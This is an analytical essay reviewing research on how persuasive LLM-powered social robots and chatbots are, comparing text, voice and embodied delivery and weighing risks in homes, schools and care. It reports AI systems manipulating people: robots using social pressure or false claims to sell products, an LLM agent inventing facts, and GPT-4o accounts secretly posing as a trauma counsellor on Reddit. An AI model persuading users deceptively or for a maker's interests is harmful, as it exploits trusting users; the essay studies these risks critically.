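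Being recognisable as a machine gives a robot no advantage over a voice assistant or a clearly labelled chatbot, because everyone knows that those are machines too. A robot might even be less persuasive. Pepper has a face, nods and appears to listen, which might make people feel that it has a mind they could change, and so argue with it more than they would with a loudspeaker. This is a guess, because Tomaino studied what people believed about a chat partner, not robots. Researchers could easily test it by counting the objections in transcripts from a robot and from a loudspeaker with the same voice.

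### An expressive robot that makes mistakes

The gestures and gaze that make a robot engaging may also change how people react when it fails. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied this with 50 men who talked with a Pepper robot. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, a hidden operator controlled the robot from a script. The robot made eye contact, gestured and nodded with half of the men, and said the same things without moving to the other half.

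Each man had three sessions with the robot, each beginning with small talk. He then chose which of three items would be most useful for surviving on a desert island, and the robot argued for one he hadn't chosen. He also ranked five paintings and could change his ranking after hearing the robot's criticism. The robot's reasoning made sense in the first two sessions, but in the third it made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices illogically, interrupted him and asked him to repeat himself.

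The researchers counted how often the men changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion. The robot's influence, measured this way, fell by more than half once it began to make mistakes. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), who worked on the experiment, write in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that errors reduced both trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive.

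The men's reactions to the errors did differ. A sensor on the forehead showed more activity in brain regions involved in thinking about other minds when the expressive robot made errors. Oxytocin, a hormone often associated with bonding, rose in the men's saliva during the errors. Men with higher oxytocin trusted the expressive robot less and followed its advice less often. The researchers interpret this as wariness, as if the men were dealing with a person who had broken a social rule rather than a faulty machine.

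This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for the chain from brain activity to hormone to behaviour comes from exploratory analyses of a small sample. In the main experiment, the mistakes also came in each man's last session, when he had already spent a long time with sensors on his head, so boredom could explain some of the lost influence. Further analyses with a varied order pointed in the same direction but added little support. Topoglu and colleagues conclude that expressiveness can make errors disproportionately damaging to trust, but both robots lost trust and influence, and it remains unclear how much more influence an expressive robot loses than a motionless one.

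The mistakes resemble those of real LLM robots, which mishear people and ask for information they have already received. If a lively body makes such mistakes more damaging, they could cancel out part of what gaze and gestures add. Experiments with unreliable speech recognition would then underestimate what a body can do for a robot that works well. But both versions of Pepper were in the room, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would forgive the same mistakes more readily from a loudspeaker.

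## What spoken delivery does to a language model's advantage

A language model in a robot speaks instead of writing. That could matter a lot, because the experiments in which LLMs beat expert humans at persuasion used text, and the models seem to have won mainly by writing more.

### Where the advantage in text came from

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the four preregistered experiments mentioned earlier, in which AI models beat elite debaters. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated a position on a British policy issue, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

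The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers, chosen over four rounds. Among the 19 canvassers, the median number of career conversations was about 10,000. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Effect compared with control group | AI's lead |
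|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points on average. The estimated effect of the best individual human persuader was 4 points smaller.

The coaching gave 43 debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

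Limiting the AI to human message length and speed removed its lead over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with a plausible range from −1.7 to 1.6. The restricted AI took 92 seconds to send 55 words, while the unrestricted one wrote 294 almost at once.

People's ratings suggest that the restricted AI was less persuasive because it provided less information. Ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of how understood people felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7. The number of factual claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how much they changed opinions.

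However, that correlation rests on 13 averages, and nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. It also doesn't fit the tie very well, because the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, judging by the reported increase, yet did as well as an AI that made 12. Each claim may be more persuasive when a human makes it. The restriction also changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show whether people minded the shorter messages or the long waits.

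Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

### Raising money by text

In the fourth experiment, people chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

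That makes the AI just over three times as effective, although an earlier version of the paper put it at nearly three times. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The estimate of the AI's lead, 14.7 pence, is more precise, with a range from 11.3 to 18.1. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

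Canvassers normally talk to people, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage. They also couldn't paste in prepared answers or start typing before the other person had replied.

It is less clear that the amount of information explains the donation result, because the researchers didn't test a slower AI in that experiment. They also note that in earlier work, conversations with a lot of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. A robot that asks for donations might therefore lose less of its persuasive advantage by speaking than one that argues about policy.

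### How much a robot can say in 14 minutes

People can usually read faster than a robot can comfortably speak, so speech should reduce how much information a model conveys. How much less persuasive this would make the model can only be inferred, because Hackenburg's group tested only text.

Suppose people read 240 words a minute and both the robot and its listener speak 150. These are round figures, not measurements. The conversations in the first experiment had a median of seven turns and 14 minutes, or two minutes per turn. Reading a 294-word reply takes 74 seconds, which leaves 46 seconds to write an answer, enough for about 26 words at the debaters' writing pace.

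A robot needs 118 seconds to speak the same 294 words. With a three-second pause, as in the Pepper pilot, and about 10 seconds for the listener to say 26 words, the whole turn takes 131 seconds instead of 120. The robot speaks more slowly than people read, but the listener makes up most of the lost time by talking instead of typing.

Listeners probably won't stop at 26 words, though. Valli (2026), in *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews*, compared 252 AI-led interviews and found that spoken answers contained 236 per cent more words than typed ones. In 957 debates between university students and an AI opponent, students who spoke also used more words than those who typed. They repeated themselves more but explored a wider range of ideas. A 236 per cent increase would lengthen the 26-word answer to 87 words, which takes 35 seconds to say.

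A robot is also unlikely to talk for two minutes at a time, so the table includes 55-word replies, the length the restricted AI used.

| Conversation of 14 minutes | Words from the model | Change from text |
|---|---|---|
| Text, 294-word replies | 2,060 | – |
| Robot, 294-word replies, 26-word answers | 1,890 | −8% |
| Robot, 294-word replies, 87-word answers | 1,590 | −23% |
| Robot, 55-word replies, 26-word answers | 1,310 | −37% |
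| Robot, 55-word replies, 87-word answers | 770 | −63% |

The result depends more on turn-taking than on speaking speed. If the robot spoke 180 words a minute instead of 150, the loss in the third row would shrink from 23 to 12 per cent. The restricted AI would have delivered only about 385 words in seven turns, so even the robot in the last row says twice as much.

A rough estimate of the effect on persuasion follows from the difference between the two AI versions. The unrestricted AI made 37 claims and the restricted one 12, and the unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as the researchers' analysis assumes, then:

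loss = 4.2 × ln(37 ÷ claims) ÷ ln(37 ÷ 12)

With long replies and long answers, the robot would make about 28 claims at the density the AI used in text, and would lose about 1 point out of 13. The robot in the last row would make about 14 claims at that density and lose 3.7 points. The restricted AI packed claims more densely into its short messages, and at that density the last-row robot would make 24 claims and lose 1.6 points.

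These estimates assume that a spoken claim is as persuasive as a written one. It may not be, since a listener can't go back over the reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, and that number is easy to see in a long message on a screen. But a reader can skim a long message, while someone listening to a robot has to wait for it to finish.

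Speech should reduce a language model's advantage more when the robot is compared with a human adviser. A health coach talks about as fast as a robot does, so the robot can't be more persuasive by saying five times as many words.

An older result from OpenAI fits this expectation. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test in which a human or GPT-4o's voice tried to persuade more than 3,800 people in the United States on political topics. Conversations with the AI shifted opinions 65 per cent as much as conversations with a human, and recorded clips of the AI shifted them 78 per cent as much as human recordings. A week later, the effect was 0.8 per cent for AI conversations and −0.72 per cent for AI clips.

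Pace may not be the reason, because the model was an early voice model and may have argued less well or sounded less natural. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as a low persuasion risk and its text as marginally medium, but it had compared the text with articles by professional writers, so the two ratings are a poor guide to whether text persuades more than speech.

### What a voice may add

A voice can also make the same words more persuasive. *How the Voice Persuades* (Van Zant and Berger, 2019) reports four experiments on people who deliberately changed vocal qualities such as pitch or volume to persuade listeners. The results suggest that this works, even when listeners notice the attempt, because it makes speakers seem more confident without making them seem less sincere. The speakers were human, so the benefit for a robot depends on how well a synthetic voice can do the same.

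A robot's persuasiveness may also depend on how closely its voice resembles the listener's. According to Nautilus, research in the *Journal of Marketing Research* found that voices similar to a listener's own sounded more persuasive. A robot with one fixed voice will sound more like some listeners than others, which adds noise to an experiment. A robot that copied each listener's voice would raise ethical problems.

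There are also reasons to expect only a small benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and an experiment in which skilled, non-judgmental listening during video conversations didn't increase persuasion.

### Phone calls from an AI

*Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment on AI persuasion by researchers at Brigham Young University and Purdue University. They recruited about 4,300 US adults in May and June 2025 to talk with an AI by phone. Half discussed spending on national defence, and the rest discussed aid to the poor. The researchers randomly gave the AI a male or a female voice and measured each person's attitude with three questions.

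According to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Век, the AI in the calls ran on GPT-4o and used 14 synthetic voices with different accents. It asked for each person's opinion, then gave several arguments for the opposite side. Participants knew beforehand that they would talk with an AI, although it didn't introduce itself as one during the call.

On average, people moved towards the AI's position. They moved more on defence than on aid to the poor, and women tended to move more than men. The calls lasted only two or three minutes. At 150 words a minute, even three minutes of uninterrupted speech would be 450 words, about the length of one and a half AI replies in the text experiments. An AI voice therefore doesn't seem to need to give a lot of information to have some effect.

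The shift is the difference between participants' answers before and after the call, so part of it could be drift. Participants rated both issues beforehand. If they rated both again afterwards, any change on the issue they hadn't discussed would show how much answers drift without an argument.

Male and female voices were about equally persuasive overall. But *The Sound of Persuasion*, the Brigham Young group's own summary, reports that female voices, unlike male ones, were less persuasive when they argued for positions that clash with gender stereotypes. This finding is exploratory and needs a new test. The overall result suggests that choosing a male or female voice for a robot will usually make little difference to persuasion.

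The experiment compared one voice with another, and everyone talked by phone, so it can't show whether the same model would have changed more minds in a text chat.

### The same model by text and by voice

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* found GPT-5 persuasive in both text (32 people) and audio (24 people), but the study didn't randomly assign people to the two groups. Audio clips were limited to 30 seconds, or about 75 words at the pace assumed above, so a spoken LLM can apparently persuade in short turns.

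*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT with text only, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and crossed these formats with three kinds of conversation topic. It examined people's well-being and how they used the chatbot, rather than whether the chatbot could change their opinions. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial with a very similar design, which examined whether people would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. A persuasion experiment could use the same kind of random assignment and give the model a position to defend.

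To separate the effects of pace, voice and body, such an experiment would need one model with the same list of arguments in every group:

- text that appears all at once
- text that appears at the pace of speech
- the robot's voice from a loudspeaker
- the robot itself
- a conversation about something unrelated

The first two groups differ only in pace. Comparing slow text with the loudspeaker shows what the voice adds, and comparing the loudspeaker with the robot shows what the body adds. People in all groups should answer aloud, because otherwise the text groups would also lose time typing. Every conversation should last equally long, and the researchers should record how many words and claims each person received. If the robot persuades less than text overall but just as much per claim, slow delivery is the likely reason. If it persuades less even when people have received the same claims,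 something about listening to it probably makes it less persuasive.

Judging by its confidence interval, the comparison between the restricted and unrestricted AI could reliably detect a difference of about 1.9 points, with almost 1,400 conversations in the smaller group. Detecting a loss of 1 point would take nearly four times as many. The Brigham Young experiment shows that researchers can recruit thousands of people for conversations with an AI voice, so they could compare text with speech on that scale. A laboratory with one Pepper robot could not run that many conversations, so it could only test whether the robot's body makes a large difference.

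## From laboratory results to risk in homes, schools and care

A robot that persuades someone to move ten imaginary francs to another charity has done no harm. Such persuasion usually becomes harmful only if the robot meets the same person often, pursues an aim that isn't the person's own and changes them in a lasting way, and nobody else steps in to correct it.

Suppose a widower has a robot that reminds him to take his tablets, and its maker earns a commission on a food supplement. Recommending the supplement once might have no effect, but doing so every morning for a year could, particularly if he has few visitors. If his daughter checks the bills each month, she may stop the purchases after a few bottles.

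There are exceptions. A robot can do harm in a single conversation if it persuades a user to sign away their savings. A robot that pursues the user's own aims can also do harm if its advice is wrong. In the online allocation experiment, the LLM agent invented facts without any motive to deceive. Studies in schools, homes and clinics provide some evidence on these conditions, but rarely on more than one at a time.

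### When a robot tutor is wrong

González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025), in *Sense and Sensibility*, tested how readily students accept a robot's answers, including wrong ones. Forty Swedish high-school students (average age 17.7) each discussed eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits, a topic they had covered in class, with Furhat, a robot head with a face projected onto it. The robot ran without a hidden operator, but the researchers scripted its arguments so they could control when it was wrong.

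For each statement, the student first chose an answer on a screen. The robot then gave its own answer and four arguments for it, and the student answered again. The robot was right about six statements and wrong about the two that had been easiest in a test a month earlier. Students received no feedback on their answers.

They initially disagreed with the robot 139 times and switched to its answer in 117 of these cases. When the robot was wrong, they switched in 34 of 45 disagreements.

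| Robot's answer | Correct first answers | Switched after disagreeing | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (6 statements) | 146 of 240 (61%) | 83 of 94 (88%) | 229 of 240 (95%) |
| Wrong (2 statements) | 45 of 80 (56%) | 34 of 45 (76%) | 11 of 80 (14%) |

Thirty of the 40 students ended up wrong about both statements the robot got wrong, and only one was right about both. Answering twice can't alone explain this, because it wouldn't make students much better on six statements and much worse on the other two. But no group read the same arguments on a screen, so the experiment doesn't show whether the robot itself made them more convincing.

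The students may not have had firm beliefs to give up. Guessing on eight true-or-false questions gives four correct answers on average, and the students initially averaged 4.8. Following the robot was also a reasonable strategy for an unsure student. The average score rose to 6.0, exactly what a student would get by always agreeing with the robot. Deferring to the robot improved the students' scores overall but also led them to accept its mistakes.

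The researchers varied the robot's wording, pace, pauses and facial expressions on four of the statements it got right, so that it seemed certain, neutral or uncertain. Students switched in 94.4 per cent of disagreements with the certain robot, 82.6 per cent with the neutral one and 71.4 per cent with the uncertain one. The difference between the certain and uncertain robots was significant after the researchers adjusted for ability and difficulty (p = 0.001). But the percentages for those two robots represent only 17 of 18 disagreements and 10 of 14, and comparing those counts directly gives p = 0.14.

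González-Oliveras and colleagues recommend that robots sound less certain when their information may be unreliable. This is sensible for LLM robots, which can state an invented fact as confidently as a real one. However, the robot in their experiment always sounded neutral when it was wrong, so the results can't show whether sounding hesitant would have protected students from its errors.

Students who used LLMs more than average were more likely to follow the robot's wrong answers (p = 0.038). That could mean familiarity with AI makes people less critical of it. But the researchers could compare at least two dozen questionnaire items in this way, so one or two such results could easily be chance.

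There was no follow-up, so it isn't clear whether the students still believed the wrong answers a week later. A teacher may correct them at school, but a child who learns from a robot at home may have nobody to do this. LLM robots for much younger children already exist. In *ELLA*, Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026) put one in the homes of ten preschool children for eight days, where it told interactive stories to teach language the parents selected. They studied how the children engaged with the robot, not whether a four-year-old would notice when it was wrong.

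### Robots as health coaches

Researchers have designed robots to influence people more openly for health coaching than for any other use. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of robots that encouraged people to exercise, eat well, take medicine or adopt other healthy habits. It identified 24 strategies, many of them ordinary coaching, such as giving feedback on performance (23 studies) and giving instructions (19 studies).

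Other strategies relied on social pressure. Some robots said that most people had already taken a drink, and one said that physiotherapists had programmed it. In one study, a robot taunted people with remarks like "Can you even make it?" as they exercised.

Robots could also use these techniques to sell things. A robot can say "Most people have taken one" to promote a glass of water or a bottle of supplements, and the claim may be untrue in either case. Xu and colleagues warn that persuasive robots operate close to the line between support and coercion. They also suggest studying whether robots could influence people by expressing care, as partners do when they say "Your health really matters to me". Expressing care might help someone exercise, but it could also make it harder to refuse a robot promoting its maker's products.

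The review provides little evidence on whether these robots change behaviour for long. Fourteen of the 18 laboratory studies and 11 of the 20 field studies consisted of a single session. Only 12 of the 39 studies set out to measure a robot's overall effect, and some of those had no comparison group. Twenty studies measured the most common outcome, how motivated people said they were, often with a single question. Thirteen used sensors to measure behaviour. The last database search was in October 2024, so most of the robots were probably scripted.

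### What happens over several weeks

Longer trials of LLM robots are beginning to appear. Kian, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises*, report on 38 university students in what seems to be the same home trial as their earlier study of engagement and disclosure. One group did daily therapy exercises with the Blossom robot for 15 days, another did them with a chatbot for the same period, and a third used ordinary worksheets.

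The exercises were compulsory for the first eight days and optional for the last seven. The optional week is a good test of influence on behaviour, because each session took about half an hour and students could stop. Everyone received daily email reminders, so skipping a session was more likely to be a choice than an oversight.

Kian and colleagues mainly highlight results on well-being rather than adherence. Psychological distress fell significantly in the robot and worksheet groups, but not in the chatbot group. This doesn't establish that the robot was better than the chatbot. With only about 13 students per group, one fall could easily be significant and the other narrowly not, even if the two were almost equal. The worksheets also worked without any AI, so students didn't need generated conversation to improve.

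*Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* (Konijn, Peeper and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at whether people continue. Both trials used cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). In the paper's first experiment, students had three sessions within a week with a preprogrammed NAO robot, an avatar on a screen or a text-only website. Four of the 43 students dropped out, all from the text group. If dropping out had been equally likely in every group, all four would have come from the text group about one time in 81.

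That is some evidence that a face or body helps people stick with therapy, but not that a robot does this better than an avatar, since no one dropped out of either group. Students in the robot group also had to go to where the robot was. Having an appointment may have made them feel more committed, which wouldn't happen with a robot at home.

*Bloom* (2025) again found different results for beliefs and behaviour. In this four-week trial, 54 people used an exercise-coaching phone app with or without an LLM coach. Those with the LLM reported stronger beliefs that exercise was good for their health, but data from wearable devices showed no clear advantage in how much they moved. Across both groups, the number of people who met the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week doubled. With about 27 people per group, the trial had 80 per cent power only for effects of about d = 0.76 or larger, so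 it could have missed a useful benefit from the LLM.

The conditions for harm are most likely to occur together in care homes and hospitals, where people may talk with a robot every day and have few visitors to question its advice. But trials there have mostly measured outcomes other than whether people follow that advice. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* covers eight studies with 611 people, lasting from two to 12 weeks, whose main outcomes were depression and loneliness. In *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*, Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2025) studied a robot's performance in a hospital geriatric unit and how users engaged with it and perceived it.

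Nor do these trials show what happens when a robot keeps making the same argument. After a single conversation with GPT-4o in the British political experiments, about 40 per cent of the effect remained a month later. If an effect fades at a steady rate, that means about 81 per cent is left after a week. Suppose each conversation shifts an attitude by 2 points and the robot repeats it weekly. The total shift just after a conversation would then approach:

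2 ÷ (1 − 0.81) = 10.5 points

This is about five times the effect of one conversation. The estimate is probably too high, because people are likely to find the tenth repetition less convincing than the first. But it shows that an effect that fades can still matter when the robot can renew it by repeating the conversation.

People may also stop using the robot. In *Exercise Specialists Evaluation of Robot-led Physical Therapy for People with Parkinsons Disease* (2025), one specialist expected patients to talk to a robot occasionally "and then just put it on the side". Researchers can check whether this happens using the robot's records. The six-week home study in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026), which also used Blossom for therapy exercises, logged when the robot was on and what people entered during the exercises.

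### The dispute over persuasion outside experiments

Some researchers doubt that the large effects in chatbot experiments will translate into much influence outside them, but the experiments are hard to dismiss. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people in the United States. In the first of two experiments, participants chatted with an LLM, watched a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement, or saw nothing political, as a control group. The table shows how much the chats and the advertisements each raised the share of people who took their side, compared with the control group.

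| Position promoted | LLM conversation | Campaign advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| In-state college tuition for illegal immigrants | 20.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 13.6 points | 5.9 points |

The advertisement on the minimum wage failed to load, so the researchers took the figure for it from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the participants. The other comparison is stronger because it was fully randomized. Only four of the seven models were compared with advertisements. The second experiment tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but had no advertisement group. Its average effects ranged from 11.8 to 18.7 points.

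The models also had more time to persuade people. In the first experiment they wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, whereas someone speaking at 150 words a minute would fit 75 to 150 words into the advertisement. Chen and colleagues measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the results don't show whether the advantage lasted.

Prompting these models to use information did not make them more persuasive overall, and it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. By contrast, the same kind of prompt worked best in the British experiments by Hackenburg's group. A robot's designer therefore can't assume that a persuasive strategy will work equally well with a different model.

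In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that LLMs can persuade people but argues that getting their attention is much harder. Experimenters pay participants to have a conversation, whereas a campaign has to find people willing to have one. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an LLM and $100 with traditional methods, a real but not overwhelming saving. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly notes of its own research that it is unclear how far people would choose to have such conversations outside an experiment.

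In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further and argues that there is no sign of large effects in the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 US midterm elections, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of it. Yet Democrats did about four points better than polls had predicted in key races. OpenAI's first report on covert foreign operations that used its models covered five, and none gained much of an audience.

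The election result is weak evidence because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Most of the money also went on AI-generated videos, while the experiments tested conversations with an LLM. A video can't answer a viewer's objections, so its failure wouldn't show that these conversations are ineffective.

Figures on campaign texts are more relevant. Tadepalli, citing CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, writes that only 1.7 per cent of the voters one campaign targeted responded to its chatbots. Of those, 10 to 20 per cent stayed engaged for an hour or more. If the campaign contacted 100,000 voters, 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay that long. Even if each of these long conversations shifted opinions by 10 points, the average shift among all 100,000 would be only 0.02 to 0.03 points, so a very persuasive chatbot can have almost no effect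 on an electorate.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments, but describes an exception. Researchers from Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post on a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their views. The accounts seem to have ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds. Some also used false identities, such as that of a trauma counsellor. This fits Simon's argument, because people on that forum had already offered their attention.

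### A robot that already has its user's attention

The calculation about campaign texts looks very different for a robot at home, because the difficulty of getting people's attention protects its user much less than it protects an electorate. The user may talk to the robot every day, perhaps because it also gives reminders or provides company. Students in a lesson and residents of a care home may have even less choice about listening.

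Simon's other argument, that it is hard to change a view someone already holds, still applies. The students who followed Furhat were often close to guessing. A robot is therefore more likely to influence which supplement its owner buys than how they vote. But people have no firm views on many of their purchases, so a persuader can still profit by influencing what they buy.

A person who listens to a robot's reminder also won't necessarily listen to its argument. At 150 words a minute, a robot would need about four minutes to say the 614 words that the models wrote in the American experiment. Its owner might listen to one sentence at breakfast and then leave the room. So researchers can't assume that each day with a robot at home would have the same effect as a conversation that participants were paid to have.

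Social robots are still too rare for this kind of influence to matter much in an election, so for now the risk is mainly to individual users. That could change if one company sold a great many of them. The company could then rewrite the system prompt on all its robots at once, and each would already be in a home with someone used to taking its advice.

### Using the same measurements for help and harm

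A robot's ability to influence a person every day could also make it useful. Therapists often give patients exercises to do between sessions, and patients who do them tend to improve more, but many skip them. According to Konijn and colleagues, people drop out of online therapy about twice as often when no professional guides them. The robot that Kian and colleagues used cost about $450 to build, including its small computer. If it got people to finish a course of therapy, it could be a cheap way to help those who are waiting for a therapist or can't afford one.

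The Parkinson's specialists were generally hopeful that a robot could help patients keep up their exercises at home, where they have nobody to remind them or explain a movement. One called home use the "number one" purpose for such a robot.

To find out whether a robot improves attendance at therapy, researchers would randomly assign patients to have the robot or not and count the sessions they attend. They could use the same design to test whether the robot can sell an unnecessary supplement, by counting the bottles patients buy. An experiment that shows a robot can get reluctant patients to exercise is therefore also evidence that it might get them to do other things, such as buying a supplement they don't need.

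The two effects may differ in size, because people may follow advice more readily when it serves a goal they already have. Researchers could test this by asking participants what they want before they meet the robot, then randomly assigning the robot to recommend either what they want or a harmless alternative. If participants followed both recommendations equally often, their own goals would be giving them little protection.

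The Furhat study similarly compared the robot's correct and incorrect answers. Students who disagreed with the robot switched to its answer 88 per cent of the time when it was right and 76 per cent when it was wrong, even though its errors were on the easiest statements. A better tutor would raise the first figure and lower the second, but making the robot more persuasive could raise both.
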